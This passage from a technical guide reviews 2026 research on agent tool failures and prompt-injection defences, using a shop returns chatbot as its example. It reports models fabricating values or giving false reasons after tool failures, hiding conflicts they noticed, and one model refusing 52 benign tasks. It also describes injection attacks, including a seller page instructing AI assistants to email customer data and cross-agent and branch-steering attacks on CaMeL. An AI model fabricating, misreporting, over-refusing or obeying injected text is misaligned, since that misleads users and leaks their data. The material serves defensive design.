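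These results are a reason to test removing tool descriptions, but they don't show that removal improves a final answer. The models answered from memory, whereas a final call should rely on retrieved evidence. Paturi and colleagues also didn't test a setting that forbids tool calls. In the condition closest to a final call, the conversation already contained a successful tool call, but the next question still didn't need the tool. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they lost another 232 that they had previously kept. The experiment ran each question only once per condition, and several of the models are now old.

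Some of this suppression might be welcome to the shop, since the model should not fill in a missing return period from memory. The shop shouldn't copy the added instruction, which encourages answers from general knowledge. It could instead tell the model that the tools are no longer available but the results above are, and that it must answer from those results.

A sensible starting point is to keep the tool descriptions, forbid calls, and check the logged final answers for replies such as "I can only look up orders." If these appear when the evidence was sufficient, the shop can rerun the same conversations without the descriptions and compare the answers. The extra processing would be small for a short exchange about one return.

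## Handling missing, broken or false tool results

Suppose the shop's order lookup reports success, but the delivery date reads "REDACTED" because someone changed a permission setting. The model knows the return period but has no date to count from. It should tell the customer that it can't work out the return deadline because the lookup didn't return a delivery date. It might mistakenly make up a date or claim that shop policy forbids it to discuss deliveries.

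An unsignalled failure is a tool result marked as successful that contains no usable value. A signalled failure, such as a timeout, comes with an error status. A tool can also return a usable value that is false, such as the delivery date of another parcel. Simple software checks can catch many missing and broken values, but they can't distinguish a false date in the right format from a true one.

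### Failures that look like successes

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model tells the user when its tool has failed. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 invented internal systems in areas such as banking, orders and flights. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced a tool call on the first turn, allowed more calls on the next two and then forbade them. Every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying could not help.

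The questions covered eight types of failure equally. Two of these, server errors and timeouts, were signalled. In the other six, the tool returned an "ok" status, but the result was redacted, corrupted, outdated, empty, cut off or missing the necessary field.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. A larger model from the same family gave each response one of four labels. Applied to the redacted delivery date, they would work like this:

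| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | "The order system didn't return a delivery date." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I'm not allowed to see delivery dates." |
| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "It seems to have arrived on 3 November, but this may be wrong." |
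| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "It arrived on 3 November." |

Sethi and colleagues counted unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. Fabrication includes repeating the unusable text, as in "Your order arrived on REDACTED". The rates don't separate repeating the text from inventing a date, although an invented date is much more likely to mislead a customer.

The main analysis used 688 of the questions. The other 336 were outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal that gave this reason was accurate.

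When a short prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 97 of the 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest. All but one of these were fabrications, and the model almost never hedged.

| Tool result | Dishonest with the short prompt | Dishonest when the prompt did not mention tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
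| Missing field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Result cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |

With the short prompt, the model responded dishonestly to none of the 172 signalled failures and to 97 of the 516 unsignalled ones (18.8%). The rate was highest when other text appeared where the answer should have been. Each row covers only 86 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

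The prompts that come with agent toolkits did not prevent the problem. The rate was 12.06% with smolagents' prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's, although the last two came from a simpler test without the live loop. CrewAI's prompt also had the strongest wording about giving a final answer, which is a reason for caution when writing an instruction that forces one. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine toolkits and found no instructions for handling a failed tool in any of them.

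Tools in real use also fail without reporting an error. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology resources that scientists can connect to agents and confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases. Most came from the resource's programming interface or the code connecting the resource to the agent. For example, one interface returned no organism for a biological model even though the resource's website showed one. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete. The tests targeted suspected faults, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

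### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses by adding a prompt instruction that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on one line before its answer. The instruction told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and listed examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

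| Prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Original short prompt | 14.10% |
| Instruction to verify the result added | 6.54% |
| Instruction to verify in place of the instruction to use the tool's value | 4.51% |
| Status line added | 0.87% |

The status line cut the number of dishonest responses from 97 to six. It corrected 92 and made one honest response dishonest.

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state. A model told to verify a result can find it unusable and still have no permitted response except an answer. The word FAILED permits the model to abstain. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the failure state. The status instruction also listed the kinds of failure in the test and made the model commit to a verdict before answering, and either could account for part of the improvement.

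The same instruction also worked with the toolkits' own prompts, though less completely. It reduced the rate to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and 5.81% with smolagents'. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the invented systems set aside for testing.

Software can also read the status line. At least 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, whereas 46% to 49% of the responses with no status line were fabrications. The shop's software could remove the line and continue if the response is marked OK, and send a fixed message if it is marked FAILED. If the line is missing, the software should retry or send the fixed message. The model can still omit the line, but code enforces what happens next. A fixed message also keeps customers from seeing a false explanation below a correct FAILED line, a problem observed in the study.

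The evidence for the status line has limits. The tools were simulations that returned prepared text. The researchers tested the line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they tried the instruction to verify, which helped, on three other models. One person checked the judging model's labels on a sample of 30 responses.

Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The reported results don't show how often the line would make a model reject a good delivery date. A shop can measure this by replaying a few hundred logged questions with good tool results and counting how often the model writes FAILED.

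### Partial results

A status line is less likely to help when a tool returns only part of the data, because the model has something usable and may not notice the gap. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied this with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and introduced nine types of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer.

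Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, fabricated an answer in 17.3%, and reported the problem or gave no result in the remaining 37.1%. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it depended strongly on the fault. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, they reported the problem or gave no result.

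In one run, the tool returned only half of a sales table. The agent added those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The arithmetic was right, and every number came from a tool result.

The researchers also varied the content of a failed result while keeping everything else the same. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit denial in 16.0%. A clear signal reduced fabrication with these tools too, but didn't eliminate it as it had in the simpler test. This may be because the tasks were longer, so an agent that met an error could look elsewhere and make a new mistake.

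An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value had a similar limit. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but when data was partial, the rate went from 38% to 40%. Kaynar and colleagues point out that such an instruction can't help an agent that hasn't detected that its data is incomplete. If the policy search returns the 30-day rule but cuts off the exception for sale items, the model could write OK without detecting the omission.

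Agents fabricated less when they reasoned in writing before acting. Without that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A team that turns off reasoning in the final call to save time should test the change on faulty tool results as well as good ones.

### Marking failures before the model reads them

Models report failures much more reliably when the tool result includes an explicit failure signal, so the software between the tool and the model should add one wherever it can. Sethi and colleagues suggest adding this signal but did not test it. For an order record, code can check that the delivery date is a real date, no earlier than the order and no later than today. If the check fails, the code can change the status to an error, state that the delivery date is unavailable, and keep the rest of the record.

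A search tool is harder to check because it normally returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports that it found nothing. They removed the Wikipedia articles that contained the answers to 557 questions. The search tool then returned either its usual passages or one of several messages. The table shows how often two of the models abstained, averaged over the two sets of questions.

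| What the search tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 14% | 28% |
| The usual passages with a low-confidence warning | 18% | 29% |
| Only a code meaning "no result" | 90% | 50% |
| An explanation that it found nothing reliable | 94% | 57% |
| The explanation, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% |

The warning had little effect while the irrelevant passages remained. A shop that doubts a passage should therefore withhold it instead of putting a warning above it, at least with models like these.

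Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, abstained on only 3.2% of the unanswerable questions when the tool returned a message that it had found nothing, compared with 1.4% when it returned irrelevant passages. They mostly answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or hedging on 43%. An instruction in the system prompt worked better than the tool's message, but raised abstention only to 17.3%. Models can often answer questions about Wikipedia content from memory, but not questions about a customer's delivery date.

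In these tests, the software was given advance information about which questions had no answer. Real detectors were much less accurate. One based on search scores caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. Chandradevan and colleagues note that when the model acts on a false rejection, the user loses an answer. A small shop has an easier problem, because it can keep a list of current policy pages and check whether the search returned one of them.

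### Results that are plausible but false

A tool result can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered correct tool results to contain false facts, not planted instructions, and measured how often 14 models repeated those facts.

The first tool was a web search, which the models used to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. In the plausible version, the false answer was a real value that had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, the results listed Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current chancellor. Other versions used an invented name or the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11".

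The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarised papers and novels. The researchers either replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one or added a false claim and left the existing claims unchanged.

The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half the problems. A second version used much larger factors.

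The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool content in which the final answer used that content. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without tools.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
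| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

A high adoption rate for search isn't necessarily a fault, because a model's memory may be out of date. A model should usually follow the search results when asked who holds an office today. The override rate is better evidence of overreliance. Even for facts that never change, search results overrode correct answers in 53.9% of runs. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results.

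The search test was also harsher than a search that returns one bad page among several good ones. The software replaced the right answer in the results with the false one, so the models had nothing there to weigh against it.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the plausible errors 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The researchers ran each question once, so the estimates are rough. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

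The models often noticed a problem but didn't tell the user. Two Qwen models supplied their full reasoning. When they adopted a plausible error from the code tool, they noted a conflict in that reasoning in 88% to 96% of runs and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code warned the user. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

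### When the evidence and the model's memory disagree

If the final model call can use only the retrieved evidence, it will repeat a false delivery date returned by a tool. Letting the model also use its memory might correct some false results, but the model might also invent a date when the evidence has none. With a stricter limit, the model invents less but repeats more of the tools' errors.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) set out the four possible cases. They first asked each model a question without tools, then gave it a tool result they knew was right or wrong.

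| | Tool result is right | Tool result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is right** | Give the answer both support | Keep the answer from memory |
| **Memory is wrong** | Follow the tool | Reject both and abstain |

The tool and the model's memory can each be right or wrong, and no fixed preference for one over the other gives the right response in all four cases. The four instruction-tuned models in the study, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, usually followed the tool. When their memory was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool 86% to 93% of the time. When their memory was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 7% to 17% of the time. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78% to 86% of cases.

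Training could shift this preference, but often with side effects. After training with one method, a Mistral model kept its correct answers 53.4% of the time, up from 10.9%. However, it followed a correct tool only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%, and abstained after an explicit tool error only 16.2% of the time, down from 73.9%. Varlamov and colleagues tested 20 combinations of method and model, and 19 reduced abstention after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

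Access to memory also doesn't mean a model will use it well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on hard research questions and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. The models solved 26.1% on average without tools. When they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, they solved only 6.2%. The irrelevant results apparently led them away from answers they could otherwise have given. An earlier wrong answer in the conversation can have a similar effect on some models.

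The shop can avoid much of this conflict by deciding in advance which facts the model may take from memory. The delivery date and the return period should come only from tools. For arithmetic and stable public facts, a disagreement between the tool and the model's memory is a useful warning, and the model should respond by checking again or telling the user. If it silently replaced the tool's value and its memory was wrong, the user would get a wrong answer with no sign of the disagreement.

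### A second check before the final call

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions for handling a suspicious result. The "Compare" instruction was to weigh the result against the model's own knowledge and the demands of the task. The "Verify" instruction was to make one different follow-up request if the result conflicted with either. The "Disclose" instruction was to state the competing claims and explain which one the model used. The table gives averages for six models.

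| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: adoption of false results | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search: accuracy with true results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent: adoption of false results | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy with true results | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code: adoption of false results | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
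| Code: accuracy with true results | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Compare reduced adoption of false results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models doubt some true results. Verify had a smaller effect in both cases but did not reduce average accuracy. The effects varied between models. With Verify, for example, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while its adoption of false search results rose slightly.

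The experiment may understate the value of a second check, because the software altered the follow-up results in the same way as the first ones and the sub-agent returned the same false summary every time. A second request could make the model more likely to treat the result as unreliable, but it could not give the model access to an unaltered source. In the shop, repeating the order lookup would have the same weakness, whereas checking the parcel carrier's tracking record could reveal a wrong delivery date.

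*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the second source matters. The study inserted credible-looking false documents into the material that deep research agents could retrieve. With three language models running in the DeerFlow research system, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion. Having a second agent check each finished report claim by claim reduced this to between 20% and 58%, but that agent searched the same contaminated material and could find the false documents again. Adding an instruction to verify evidence during the research helped two of the models further, but for the third, the two defences together did worse than either alone.

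Timing also mattered. Across six combinations of research system and model, reports adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the false documents arrived before the research began, and 85.5% of the time when they arrived just before the final synthesis. One likely reason is that later research can turn up evidence against an early mistake, while only the answer follows the last result. A bounded design deliberately allows no research after the last result, so any second check has to happen before the software withdraws the tools. For the returns question, the shop could reserve one extra lookup and use it only if a date fails a check or two policy pages conflict.

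A second check can apply to the answer itself. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that looked for unsupported values, mostly with code, and let the agent revise a rejected answer once. The monitor also advised the agent during the run. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the tool returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half a table still agrees with the returned rows.

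#### Labels, presentation and training

Tool providers could attach a reliability label to each result. In Yang and colleagues' search test, labeling results "low" and telling models to consider the labels reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label, the adoption rate was 74.9%. Naming the source reduced adoption by 3 to 4 percentage points. These effects are small, and the provider must already know which results deserve a low rating.

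Changing how the model receives the evidence had inconsistent effects. Adoption of false code output fell from 40.2% to 3.8% when the output appeared in the prompt as ordinary context, but adoption of false search results rose from 75.4% to 82.7%. The versions also differed in whether the model had tools, so the cause is uncertain. Teams that copy evidence into a separate final call should test that arrangement directly.

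Training the models to resist false results had limited success. Teaching Qwen3-30B to prefer answers that did so reduced its adoption of false results by 4.7 points, but also reduced its accuracy with true results by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful answers increased its adoption of false results and reduced its accuracy with true ones. Another approach changed the models' internal activity while they wrote. A mild change reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false code output from 58% to 45%, but the strongest change reduced its accuracy with true output from 100% to 10%.

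### Disclosing a conflict and abstaining

The final answer should report any conflict that a second check does not settle. Varlamov and colleagues asked two people to choose the best response in 100 conflict scenarios. The pair generally preferred an answer that stated the disagreement over one that silently picked a side. When neither source was right, they preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

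Suppose the policy search returns two undated pages, one giving a return period of 30 days and the other 14. The answer could state what the agent established and what remains uncertain: "Your order arrived on 3 November. I found two return periods, 30 days and 14 days, and can't tell which applies. Please check with our staff before you send the order back."

The Disclose instruction in Yang and colleagues' test reduced adoption only slightly, but adoption is a poor measure of disclosure because an answer can use a false value and still warn the customer that another source gives a different one. Disclosure also depends on the model detecting the conflict. Code can help by comparing the return periods on the retrieved pages and adding any disagreement to the final call's input.

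An agent should abstain when the missing fact is essential. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, an agent abstains properly after a critical tool fails if it either reports the failure and states that it can't complete the task, or clearly marks which parts of its output it could not verify. Working around the failure and presenting the result as complete does not count as abstaining.

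These rules matter even more if an agent can take actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents still acted in roughly half of the test episodes in which researchers withheld a record decisive for the action. If the shop's agent can't find a delivery date, the software should block a refund that depends on the return deadline, whatever the model decides.

Too much caution can also make a model fail tasks it could otherwise complete. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) measured the share of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash failed only when a false warning was present. A prompt that put caution first raised that share from 9.8% to 86.3%. The model still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no warning, so a test on clean results alone would have missed the problem. A shop needs to test its abstention rule on good results, failed results and good results with a misleading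 warning attached.

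## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Suppose a customer's order came from an outside seller, and the policy search returns that seller's returns page. The page gives a return period of 30 days, and a paragraph further down instructs AI assistants to email the customer's phone number and past orders to an outside address. The customer never opens the page, but the model reads all of it, with the instruction in the same stream of text as the return period. If the agent has an email tool, the model may follow the instruction and send the data.

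Prompt injection is the use of untrusted text to steer an agent. A false tool result without instructions can make the answer wrong, but an injected instruction can also make the agent take an action that nobody requested.

The risk depends on who can write the text that the tools return. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) rates this risk as low for a furniture shop's chatbot that searches only the company's own material, because the company can probably trace whoever planted an instruction there. Product reviews and outside sellers' pages lack that protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the customer's own message the main danger for the shop's chatbot, since an attacker can trick a customer into pasting in malicious text.

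Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must lose access to tools that could corrupt or leak important data. Its output must also not pass on the harm, for example through a link.

Many common limits do not enforce this principle. A cap on model calls still allows harm, because one call is enough to send an email. The model may ignore a prompt that warns it about injected instructions, and a detector that screens retrieved text can miss an attack. Withdrawing the tools enforces the principle for the final call, but the model may have read the untrusted page several calls earlier, while it still had tools. For example, if the shop's agent searches the policy before looking up the order, the model chooses the order number after reading the seller's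 page.

The shop can reduce this exposure by running the policy search last and having its software supply the order number. The software should also refuse any action that the model requests after reading the page. The same precautions apply to tools that only read data if they send their arguments outside the shop. A web search, for example, sends its query to an outside service, and the query could contain the customer's phone number.

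### Six ways to separate data from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that apply the principle. Each restricts what the agent can do in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model translates the customer's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads what the action returns. A return-direct tool that calculates the deadline and writes the sentence works this way. The model can't act after the data arrives, so an instruction on the seller's page can't influence it. However, developers must foresee every kind of request, and the model can't combine or explain results.

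Plan-then-execute fixes the list of tool calls in advance, as ReWOO does. After reading the results, the model may fill in later arguments and write the answer, but it can't add a call. If the shop's plan contains only the two lookups, text on the seller's page can't make the agent send an email. A plan that already includes an email is less safe. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Injected text in the calendar can't add a second email, but it can change the body of the planned one. Broad tools weaken the protection further, since an agent whose plan only allows finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public drive. Fixing the plan also prevents the agent from choosing its next step based on what it finds.

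Profile-Then-Reason follows this pattern until it needs to repair its plan. At that point, injected text in the tool results could influence the new plan. The shop could close this gap by letting the repair change the search terms but not the list of tools.

Map-reduce divides the untrusted text among isolated model calls. If the policy search returns five pages, five calls each read one page and return either a number of days or "none". Code, or a model with tools, then combines the five values. Because each call may only return a value in this form, a malicious page can falsify its own number but can't affect how the system reads the other four. This suits filtering and simple extraction, but it works badly when one page modifies another or when the answer needs a sentence of explanation, such as an exception for opened goods.

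The fourth pattern, which software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models with separate privileges. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as RETURN_PERIOD, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the value. After reading the seller's page, the quarantined model may only write text. The privileged model may still act, but it can't adapt to a page it hasn't read. The quarantined model's text can still do harm if a tool sends it somewhere. For instance, injected instructions could lead the model to hide private data in a draft email.

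In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program instead of a plan before any data arrives. The program can call tools, pass text to quarantined models, and branch or loop according to the results. This is more flexible than a fixed list of calls, but the program still has no suitable step for a result the model didn't anticipate. As with plan-then-execute, injected text can change the content of an email the program was going to send anyway.

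Context minimisation protects against instructions in the customer's message. The model first turns the message into a tool call or database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its final answer from only that request and the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount. The manipulative text is gone by the time the model writes the quote. The model may still write freely from the results, so this pattern doesn't stop an instruction on the seller's page. Deleting the message can also remove a detail that matters, such as the customer having opened the box.

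### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines code-then-execute with rules about where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model to extract it.

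For the returns question, the plan might look like this:

```
order = look_up_order(order_number)
page = search_policy("return period", order.seller)
days = quarantined_model("Extract the return period in days",
                         page, type = integer)
deadline = order.delivery_date + days
show_customer("You can return this order until", deadline)
```

The seller's hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. That model can't send an email, and its output has to be a whole number, so the most an attacker can achieve is a false return period. The privileged model never reads the page, so nothing on the page can make it add a step.

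The plan determines which tools can run, but untrusted text can still influence the values they receive. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Suppose a plan emails a return form to an address that the quarantined model extracted from the seller's page. A policy can deny the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

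Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the first tool runs. Their software maps the plan's possible paths and checks each path as a whole against a set of rules. A shop could, for example, require staff approval before any refund. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the plan. The shop then avoids running a long series of lookups that would have ended in a refusal.

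#### Security and task success

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. They measure the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 of them.

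The loss is smaller with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to between two and four specialised agents. They ran CaMeL in every agent but left its data policies off, so the results measure only the protection gained by separating the plan from the data. Each attack success rate comes from 949 runs.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
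|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The task figures for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even when they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks.

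GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of task success with CaMeL and gained no measurable security, because none of the benchmark's attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model tested. CaMeL mainly protects such a model against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

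Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued with the wrong data. Similarly, a shop's plan could calculate a deadline from the wrong order.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the data policies also halved CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

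#### Where the separation fails

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test crossed from one agent to another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applications from a database to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. It never reached the first agent's planner, but that agent's program pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, which handled messages. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to email an outside address.

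The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, which can't depend on any tool result, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can't read. No attack succeeded after this change. Task success fell further for GPT-5.5, from 73.2% to 66.0%, but didn't change for Claude Fable 5.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a plan might change a variable only if an account balance is below some amount. If the balance is higher, the plan skips that step, and CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. The variable's unchanged value still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send that value out as public data.

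False data can also change which part of a valid plan runs, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many situations in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but the plans routinely included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it.

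A returns plan would have the same weakness if it issued a refund whenever the seller's page promised one without requiring a return. The page could then trigger the refund without containing any instruction. A branch that leads to a consequential action should therefore depend only on trusted data, such as the shop's own order record.

### Authorising each action

Some tasks require an agent to read untrusted text and then act. A customer might ask the shop to check the seller's policy and, if it allows a return, issue a refund. Several systems from 2026 let the model keep its tools, but their software checks each proposed call against what the user requested. This is weaker than withdrawing the tools, because untrusted text can still influence which authorised action the model chooses.

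#### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) begins with a separate model call that reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. This call produces a list of permissions, each of which names a tool, restricts its sensitive arguments and sets how many times the agent may use it. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission covers one payment of that amount to that recipient. If injected text then causes the model to try to pay the $100 to somebody else, the code rejects the call because the recipient doesn't match, whereas a simple list of permitted tools would allow it.

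A permission can also require an argument to come from a particular tool result. For example, the shop could require the refund amount to match the order record, so a different amount taken from the seller's page would fail the check.

If the agent needs a step that the list omits, an isolated model reviews the proposed call and can grant a new permission for that task. On ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's stored memory, removing this reviewer reduced task success under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. Removing the checks on arguments had little effect on task success but raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

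#### PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks immediately before each tool call. The first traces whether untrusted or secret data could flow into a harmful effect and, if so, proposes an intervention, usually blocking the call. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes, including the operation, target, arguments and budget.

The first check alone is too strict. On a selection of AgentDojo cases, it stopped every attack but reduced task success from 76.8% to 13.6%. The second check also stopped every attack, and task success was 64.6%. In the tested version, a call that passes the second check can proceed even if the first would have blocked it. That recovers many legitimate calls, but the paper's proof that the software has cut off dangerous data flows doesn't apply to them.

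#### Comparing them with CaMeL

Both teams also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each cell gives attack success first and ordinary task success second.

| Test and model | No defence | CaMeL | The team's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| PACE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| PACE, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |
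| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0.0% / 43.1% | 0.0% / 64.3% |
| ToolFence, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% / 59.8% | 0.0% / 37.1% | 0.0% / 57.5% |

On ordinary tasks, PACE and ToolFence had completion rates 15 to 25 percentage points higher than CaMeL's and at most three points lower than the undefended agent's. ToolFence was also much faster than CaMeL. In 200 runs with Qwen3-max, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

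The attack rates can be compared only within a row, because the PACE figures are for the most successful group of attacks and the ToolFence figures are averages over six kinds of attack. This difference may partly explain why CaMeL did so much worse in two of the PACE tests than anywhere else. The teams may also have adapted or scored CaMeL differently, so no single figure should be treated as its true rate.

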